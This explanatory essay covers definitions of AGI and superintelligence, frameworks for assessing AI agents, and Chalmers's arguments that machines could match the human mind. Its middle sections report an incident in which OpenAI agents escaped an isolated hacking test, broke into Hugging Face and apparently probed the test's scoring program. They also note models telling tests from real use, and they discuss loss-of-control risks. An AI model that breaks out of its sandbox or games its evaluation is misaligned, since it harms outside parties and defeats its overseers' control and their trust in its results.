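# Whether AI can reach human-level or superhuman intelligence, and why assessments of AI agents set the question aside

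## What the question asks and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do the mental work people do, such as playing chess, translating a letter, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. Machines have beaten the best human players at single games since the 1990s. A more ambitious goal is a machine that performs about as well as people across the whole range of mental work, usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). A machine that goes far beyond that level is usually called a superintelligence. Companies raise money on the promise of building such machines, but researchers and philosophers disagree about whether they are possible. The people who assess today's AI systems often take no position on this question and instead describe what the systems can do.

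### Four questions in one

"Can AI reach human level?" is really four questions, and different evidence bears on each.

The possibility question is whether any machine could ever match or exceed the human mind, by any method. The methods question is whether current techniques can produce such a machine. The timing question is when one might arrive. The arrival question is whether one already exists. All four questions also apply to superintelligence.

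A neuroscientist can think human-level AI is possible in principle without expecting to see it in her lifetime or thinking that any current system comes close. If she regards the brain as a physical machine, she may see no reason why engineers could not build something else that does what a brain does. But she may also think that people learn through their bodies and from very little data, and that no amount of training on text will reproduce this.

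Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up AGI when it was unfashionable, holds a view like this. He told George Musser, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that the human level is "an arbitrary point" that machines would one day pass. He also said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself more slowly.

Some answers to these questions determine others. If AGI already exists, then it is possible and present methods are enough to build it. If no machine could ever match the human mind, the answer to all the other questions is no. But showing that AGI is possible would not show which methods would work or when it would be built, so a sound argument that machines could think someday doesn't help predict what will happen next year. A chatbot's silly mistake is also poor evidence that machines can never think, since present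 methods could fail even if AGI is possible.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions for a task, whereas most current AI systems learn the task. They consist mainly of a neural network, which *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes as a set of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a numerical score for how badly the network does at some task, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower that score. Nobody writes the resulting skill down as rules, and it is hard to work out from the weights.

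A language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. "General-purpose AI" is a common label for systems like this that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whether or not they match people's abilities.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools and software so that it can plan and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. The software around the model, called the harness, passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a bug report. The model proposes opening a file, and the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then proposes a change, and the harness makes the change, runs the tests and returns any error messages. This repeats until the tests pass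 or the budget runs out.

The harness complicates any claim about how intelligent a model is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, compares the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave her a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, tools included, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. That seems right for predicting what a system will do in use, but it means that the question "is this model at human level?" is incomplete until someone says which harness the model has.

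### Performance, consciousness and Turing's substitute

In this debate, intelligence nearly always means what a system can do. Consciousness, or having inner experience, is a separate matter. A system could in principle outdo every human scientist without feeling anything, and a mouse may feel a great deal despite its limited abilities. People easily confuse the two in conversation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean either superintelligence or something like having a soul.

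In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known attempt to assess machine intelligence without defining thinking. He replaced the question "can machines think?" with a test of behaviour called the imitation game, in which judges hold typed conversations with a computer and a human they can't see. Turing proposed that if the judges can't reliably tell which is which, they should accept the computer as intelligent.

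*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists several well-known faults of the test. It rewards seeming human, so a machine does better if it hides its fast arithmetic and fakes typing errors. Judges are also unreliable. In one contest, a judge mistook a woman for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that a machine could in theory pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table, which hardly seems like intelligence.

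Legg and Hutter accept Block's case but don't see it as an objection to their definition. If a lookup table really could solve a huge range of problems, they would call it intelligent, however absurd its internal workings. Consciousness likewise matters to their definition only so far as it changes measurable performance. This choice about what to measure leaves open whether machines are conscious and whether consciousness matters morally.

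### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it describes. Burnell and colleagues trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book that Goertzel was editing. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the original goal was a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, researchers narrowed the goal to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones.

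Aguirre asks which humans and which abilities "human-level" refers to. The definitions below differ largely on these two points.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is a test of job performance, with no separate requirement that the system can learn or understand anything. A system that only matched people wouldn't qualify, but one that outperformed them at most paid work would, even if it failed at everything people don't pay for. It is unclear whether "most" refers to wages, hours or occupations. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without referring to work.

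Google DeepMind uses a cognitive standard. Burnell and colleagues describe the milestone as a system "capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities that humans have". They divide these into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and propose comparing systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system can excel at nine faculties and still fall short on the tenth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses ten components but weights them equally in a total score, so a system that scores zero on one loses ten points out of 100.

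Both approaches set a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, instead classifies systems by performance and generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels as "Emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person), "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone), with a level zero for things that aren't AI. Generality has two values, narrow and general. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task, while general systems, in the wording reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is classified as a narrow system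 at the Virtuoso level.

The grid's main merit is separating skill from breadth. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, though barely articulate, which is why Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical skills add to a system's generality under this scheme but are not required for it. Morris and colleagues also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, which *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) lists as one of their six principles. A strict reader of OpenAI's definition might want to see AI actually take over the work from people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth also comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it.

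### Legg and Hutter's formula

All of these definitions use people as the measuring stick. Legg and Hutter wanted one that would apply equally to a fly, a human or a chess computer. They surveyed expert definitions and boiled them down to this: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here an agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and a numerical reward. A game of chess fits, and so does guessing coin tosses for money. Their formula is

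$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$ and its score is $\Upsilon(\pi)$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, while one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

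The environments have to be weighted somehow, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter weighted them by simplicity because intelligent reasoning already favors simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test.

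Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and offer the score as a definition for later practical tests to approximate. A more serious problem is that $K$ depends on which reference computer runs the programs. They reply that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for any reasonable machine. But $K$ is in an exponent, so 30 extra bits cut a weight by a factor of about a billion. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) repeats the objection that a suitable choice of computer can make any software agent optimal. The formula is more useful for defining generality than for ranking actual systems.

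### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). He deliberately leaves open how such an intellect works and whether it is conscious. He also allows for domain-specific superintelligence. Erler and Müller's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

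Some researchers set a higher standard for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. The paper requires AGI only to match the median human on most cognitive tasks, which leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI.

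### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical system might prove theorems better than any living mathematician but be unable to learn anything outside mathematics. It couldn't learn to drive, even with a car, an instructor and a thousand hours of practice.

| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on the theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | Most economically valuable work | Not AGI |
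| *Levels of AGI* | Skill and breadth, separately | Superhuman, but narrow |
| Legg and Hutter's intelligence | Reward across all computable environments | A very low score |

Under OpenAI's definition, driving is one of many jobs the system can't do. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, driving itself hardly matters because it is a physical skill. The system falls outside the grid's "general" column because it can't learn.

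Legg and Hutter's formula penalizes narrow ability the most. They work through the case of Deep Blue, which earns high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. Chess also has a small weight in the formula because its rules take many bits to describe. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, since simple regularities turn up almost everywhere. By the same reasoning, a system that was the world's greatest mathematician but could do little else would also score below that program.

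This system is not an AGI under any of the three definitions. They can give different results for a similar system that has the skills of every office profession and can work unsupervised, but still can't learn anything new. If office work makes up most economically valuable work, that system satisfies OpenAI's definition but fails the learning requirement in *Levels of AGI*.

Whether a real system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, including the one that contains *Levels of AGI*, and the economic family could not be applied without data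 on how much labour the systems had replaced. The exact tally shouldn't be given much weight, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have improved since. But the disagreement continued. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with Astra, Musser observed that AGI had arrived years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

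## How assessments of AI agents set the question aside, and why

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI agents now, and most of those decisions don't depend on whether Astra counts as AGI. The documents that inform these decisions mostly measure other things.

### What the documents measure

The document with the most official backing is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). World leaders asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on this edition. The report covers general-purpose AI, which it defines without reference to human abilities. The definition includes systems whose intelligence it would be odd to compare with a person's. For example, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, counts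 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks.

Within that subject, the report concentrates on "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. These include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, copyright, privacy and environmental damage. The new focus selects the most capable systems without comparing them with humans.

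A second kind of assessment covers products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 agents that the public can already use, among them ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The index has 45 fields for each agent in six categories, including who is accountable for the product, which tools it can use, when it needs a person's approval and how its developer tested it. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and ran no experiments on the agents, so the index mainly shows what developers disclose. Of 240 safety-related fields, 135 were empty, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 products.

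Staufer and colleagues needed a working idea of what an agent is to choose the 30. They looked at definitions from cybernetics, philosophy, software engineering and other fields but did not adopt one. They set requirements for autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality, and tied some of these to things they could check. For goal complexity, an agent must be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own after a high-level instruction. For interaction with the environment, it must have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools.

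These requirements draw on *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, in which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on four scales from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. It runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with how much the setting matters, so the same degree of control scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises as an agent becomes able to split a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other. The generality scale ends with a system that can do every cognitive task people can do. They graded four systems as examples:

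| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four systems are old, but the table still shows why a regulator might prefer four scales to one. The Waymo car is the only one of the four that can run someone over, yet on generality alone it ranks below a 2022 chatbot.

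*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its categories from law and economics, which have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act for them. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, and may misread the limits of its authority, serve someone else's interests, or hand the work to a third party. Kolt finds versions of all these problems in AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which business practices are off limits or when the agent should stop and ask, and it isn't clear who should pay if the agent harms somebody.

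### Declining the question and never raising it

For most of these authors, the question of whether to discuss AGI never comes up, so it would be wrong to say that they all refuse to discuss it.

The clearest example of setting the question aside is older and comes from a narrower field, law. In *AI and Legal Argumentation*, Eliot (2020) proposed a scale for automated legal reasoning that also borrows from the levels used for self-driving cars. Level 0 is paper files. A Level 4 system can work alone within some limited area of law, and a Level 5 system can do so across all of law, within the bounds of human intelligence. For completeness, Eliot added a Level 6 for superhuman legal reasoning, which he called a "placeholder" for something that might never occur. He said explicitly that his framework takes no side on whether superhuman AI is achievable.

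Eliot left open only whether AI could go beyond human intelligence. He thought Level 5 lay "within the extended realm of possibilities", though he saw no clear path to it.

Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines AGI as a "hypothetical" system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and has no entry for superintelligence. The word "hypothetical" implies that no such system existed when they wrote, which partly answers whether AGI has arrived but not whether it is possible.

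Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer to addressing AGI, since full generality is the top grade on one of their scales. Researchers can use such a scale to record progress towards AGI without having to argue about whether the top grade is reachable.

The other two documents contain different disclaimers. Kolt says he is not concerned with philosophers' notions of agency or with whether an AI system could be a legal person. He uses agency law only to analyse the problems and doesn't claim that courts would apply it to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of agency law, holds that a computer program cannot currently be an agent in the legal sense. Staufer and colleagues say in a footnote that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand and don't attribute intentions or consciousness to the products. Neither disclaimer is about AGI, which doesn't depend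 on consciousness or legal rights.

### Reasons for leaving it open

For many purposes, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI is reason enough to set the question aside. People also dispute what "agent" means, but Staufer and colleagues could work around that by listing their requirements and letting readers disagree with them. Listing requirements for AGI doesn't settle much, because people disagree about which requirements belong on the list.

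Another reason is that AI can cause harm without human-level ability. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960, when no machine was anywhere near human level, about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. Kolt also compares a chatbot, which can explain how to run an online phishing campaign, with an agent, which can run one. The agent is more dangerous because of what it is connected to, even if both use the same model.

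In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well a large group of them could hack. The test was supposed to be isolated. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. People could see that the breach was serious without deciding whether the agents were AGI. The agents were evidently good at hacking, so the incident doesn't show that weak systems are dangerous, but skill at hacking is far short of the ability to do everything people can do.

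Leaving AGI out also lets people with opposed views write a document together. The senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned since 2023 that machines may outsmart people and take control, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks talk of superintelligence misleads policymakers. The contributors disagreed about how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. They still agreed that capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, that evidence for several risks has grown, and that risk management is improving but insufficient.

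That agreement matters, though perhaps less than the list of names suggests. The shared findings are quite general, and a disclaimer says that the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual contributor's views. The contributors' scenarios for 2030 also range from a plateau to dramatic acceleration, which is wide enough to include nearly everyone's view.

Perhaps the most practical reason is that laws and safeguards have to be based on things people can observe. An inspector can check whether an agent has write access to a computer or needs approval before it spends money, but not whether it has general intelligence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel match oversight to their grades, suggesting that periodic review may be enough for an agent that performs a single automated task, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

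Observable properties are harder to observe in practice than they sound. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for more than half of the safety fields in the agent index. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be. Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't solve these problems, and they would make the definition hard to apply.

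### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for policy that doesn't rest on superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean that people can treat AI as a tool they control, and that it will change society at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

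In their argument about pace, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They use electric power as their model. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and most slowly where mistakes can kill people.

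Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument separates capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power if people restrict what it can access. They think engineers already know many ways to do this, such as audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, and that none of these requires the overseer to be more intelligent than the system. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of control.

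They conclude from these arguments that governments should aim for resilience, by making society better able to withstand accidents and misuse of any kind. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Such policies make sense if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could end civilisation, but if AI is a normal technology, these policies concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone at once.

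This case doesn't really set the question of superintelligence aside, because it draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's views about it. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could far surpass people, and they think people can keep control of very capable systems. Their preference for resilience depends much less on these views than their opposition to restricting powerful AI does, because measures such as better computer security help in almost any future.

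The evidence on the pace of adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million now using leading systems every week. But they found no effect on overall employment so far, only signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. Both findings are consistent with slow adoption of the kind seen with electricity, when motors were available long before factories were redesigned around them, because people can use a chatbot every week while their businesses run much as before.

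The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with the argument about power. The agents were in a test, so the slow spread of products through the economy protected nobody. Their isolation was supposed to limit their power, and it failed. OpenAI says it did not establish until July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that a failure to isolate a test environment is an ordinary engineering problem with ordinary remedies, and that OpenAI did then contain the agents. The disagreement is over whether such remedies will keep working as agents get better at finding ways out, which we can't settle by describing today's agents.

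### The objection that descriptions age and miss the largest risks

One objection to leaving AGI out is that descriptions of current systems quickly go out of date. In 2020, Eliot placed most legal computing at Level 1, with word processors and searchable documents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems passed professional licensing exams in law, and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 products in their index had been released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025, and they had rewritten most of the previous year's rules for inclusion. Laws take years to draft and pass, so a law written around the agents in such an index may come into force after those agents are gone.

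The selection of cases is also a problem. The index includes only publicly available products, not systems that companies use internally or release to a few testers. That makes sense for a catalogue, since researchers can't document systems they have no access to. But it would also exclude a swarm of agents inside a company's own evaluation, and the largest risks may well appear inside companies first.

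The worst outcomes people worry about come from AI systems that don't exist yet. If there is even a modest chance of AI that can outthink and outmanoeuvre its overseers, an assessment that leaves it out could miss most of the expected harm. On this view, a ministry that budgets only for the risks of present agents has in effect assumed that nothing much worse is coming.

Descriptions of AI systems go stale, but the scales behind them last longer. Legal software moved up Eliot's levels as it improved, and nobody had to redraw them. Bengio and colleagues define "frontier AI" as AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, so the definition moves with the technology. They also publish regularly. Companies can set capability thresholds in advance, so that a system triggers extra safeguards when it reaches them. None of these practices requires anyone to say when AGI will arrive.

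A document can cover the largest risks without discussing AGI. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Their definition doesn't say how intelligent such systems would have to be. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in came five months after publication. It wasn't a loss of control by their definition, because OpenAI regained control, but it suggests that judgments about current systems go out of date quickly.

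These replies work well for a regulator who can revise her rules every year, but less well for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to allow a particular kind of system to exist, or how to divide authority between people and machines. Those decisions depend on what later systems might be able to do, and we can't learn that from information about 30 products, however detailed.

Some authors therefore address the question directly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers what would happen to the legal order if AI surpassed people. This is useful even to someone who thinks superintelligence unlikely, because it tests assumptions that work on present agents need not question. Agency law, for instance, assumes a principal who can give instructions, judge the results and dismiss the agent. Kolt already doubts that the usual ways of monitoring and penalising agents will work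 on software that acts at superhuman speed and scale. If the software also understood the business far better than its owner, it is unclear in what sense the owner would still be giving the instructions.

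## Arguments that a machine could match the human mind

Who would control a superintelligent agent matters only if someone could build one, and it isn't obvious that a machine could match even human intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave two arguments that it could, one starting from the brain and the other from evolution. He broke both into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He also argued that superintelligence would follow, but the case for human-level AI doesn't depend on that claim.

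### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops us from using our abilities.

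Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Possible obstacles include a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and the kidneys fit this description, and he sees no sign that the brain is different. The premise that the brain is a machine in this sense does not require physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Chalmers himself is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, on which consciousness is not physical. A dualist can accept the premise if she thinks consciousness accompanies brain activity without changing it, because the neurons then fire just as they would without consciousness.

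The premise may fail if something nonphysical affects how neurons fire. Engineers might still be able to create or imitate it, but we couldn't assume that they could. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this kind of dualism, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

Other critics accept that we could emulate a brain but deny that the result would be intelligent. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute here by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, as Legg and Hutter did. Searle could therefore accept the argument and still say the emulation understands nothing.

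The remaining premise is that we will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers cites steady progress in simulating biological systems, but his more basic reason is that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and that we could emulate any machine by simulating its microphysics.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

In 1936 Turing described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent idea by a different method. The Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following definite rules with pencil and paper.

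That thesis is about procedures. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. This claim could be false. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop, and there could also be physical processes that follow exact laws no computer can reproduce. If the brain relied on one of these processes, it would still be a machine in Chalmers's sense, but no ordinary computer could emulate it.

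Known physics gives little reason to expect this. Computers can approximate the equations that govern fluids, electric currents and chemical reactions. They can also calculate the probabilities in quantum mechanics, though the work may grow exponentially with the number of particles. Chaos isn't a serious problem either. Tiny differences would grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and a simulated brain would soon diverge from the original. But the emulation argument needs only a system that behaves as a person might, not one that predicts what a particular person will say. Still, nobody has proved the thesis, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since it also covers undiscovered physics.

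The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain is an exception because it uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a digital computer. If neurons can exploit some exotic physics, engineers could build devices that exploit it too. This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could match the mind, but it doesn't support the claim that a data centre full of ordinary chips could. Most people who ask about AI have such a data centre in mind, so the physical Church–Turing thesis matters a great deal to their question.

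A computable process can still require far too much computation to be practical. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that following the brain's individual molecules would take about $10^{43}$ operations a second, which is far out of reach. A practical emulation would have to leave out most of the detail, and we don't know which details it could safely omit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020) reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. This is a reason to doubt that we will emulate a human brain soon, but not to doubt that it is possible.

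### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument, which doesn't require anyone to understand the brain, is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

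A critic can say that evolution had supernatural help, or that it needed a history too complex for us to repeat. A more interesting reply is that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this reply in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$ of them. Either way, everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it evolved, so we can't infer the odds from our own case alone.

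This is called an observation selection effect. It casts doubt on the inference that intelligence can't be very hard to produce because evolution produced it. The claim that intelligence is possible still holds, since one success is enough to establish it.

How much it weakens the argument depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom consider two approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers.

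They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, you were certain to be there if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

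Under SIA, you should have started out thinking tails was 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would create 100 times as many people. The two factors cancel, and you end up at 50%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is almost enough by itself to save the evolutionary argument. It implies that we should strongly favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. We should favour it even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. This seems like far too much to learn from the fact that we exist. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us should be certain that they exist. Some philosophers accept such results, but others take them as a reason to reject SIA.

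Under SSA, we can't infer from our own evolution how hard it was for us to evolve, so we need evidence that our existence didn't guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom find some in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. We would be here whether or not octopuses were clever, so their cleverness is evidence that evolving a fairly capable brain from a simple nervous system doesn't require extraordinary luck.

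The evidence has gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so that step could have been a fluke. The design of a crow's brain might not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program doesn't scale up to a mind. And no other living species has reached that level, though that may be because humans wiped out their closest competitors.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson showed that on the rare planets where every step happens in time, the gaps between hard steps are about equal on average, even if some steps are much harder than others. The habitable time left after the last step is about as long as a typical gap. The Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of five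 or six billion, so there can't have been hundreds of hard steps. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that completed them all would have done so as early as ours. Probably at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

But any single step could be arbitrarily improbable. Carter also thought the timing suggests that intelligence is rare, because if it usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the evidence rules out many ways intelligence could be very hard to evolve, and perhaps moderately supports the evolutionary argument.

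The argument still needs a reason to think that engineers can do what evolution did. One option is to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the nervous systems of all the world's animals through a billion years of evolution. To finish in a year, the simulation would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do $10^{16}$, and they calculated that even another century of improvement at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap. Engineers could avoid many of evolution's inefficiencies, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. That might reduce the computation by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$, and nobody knows which. The other option is to trust engineers to find a better method, but evolution's success doesn't show whether they will.

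### How much computation the brain needs

A computer needs far less processing power to match an adult brain than to evolve one. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, studied how much power matching the brain would take. He did the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He assumed without argument that a powerful enough computer could perform the brain's cognitive tasks, so his figures can't persuade someone who rejects the emulation argument.

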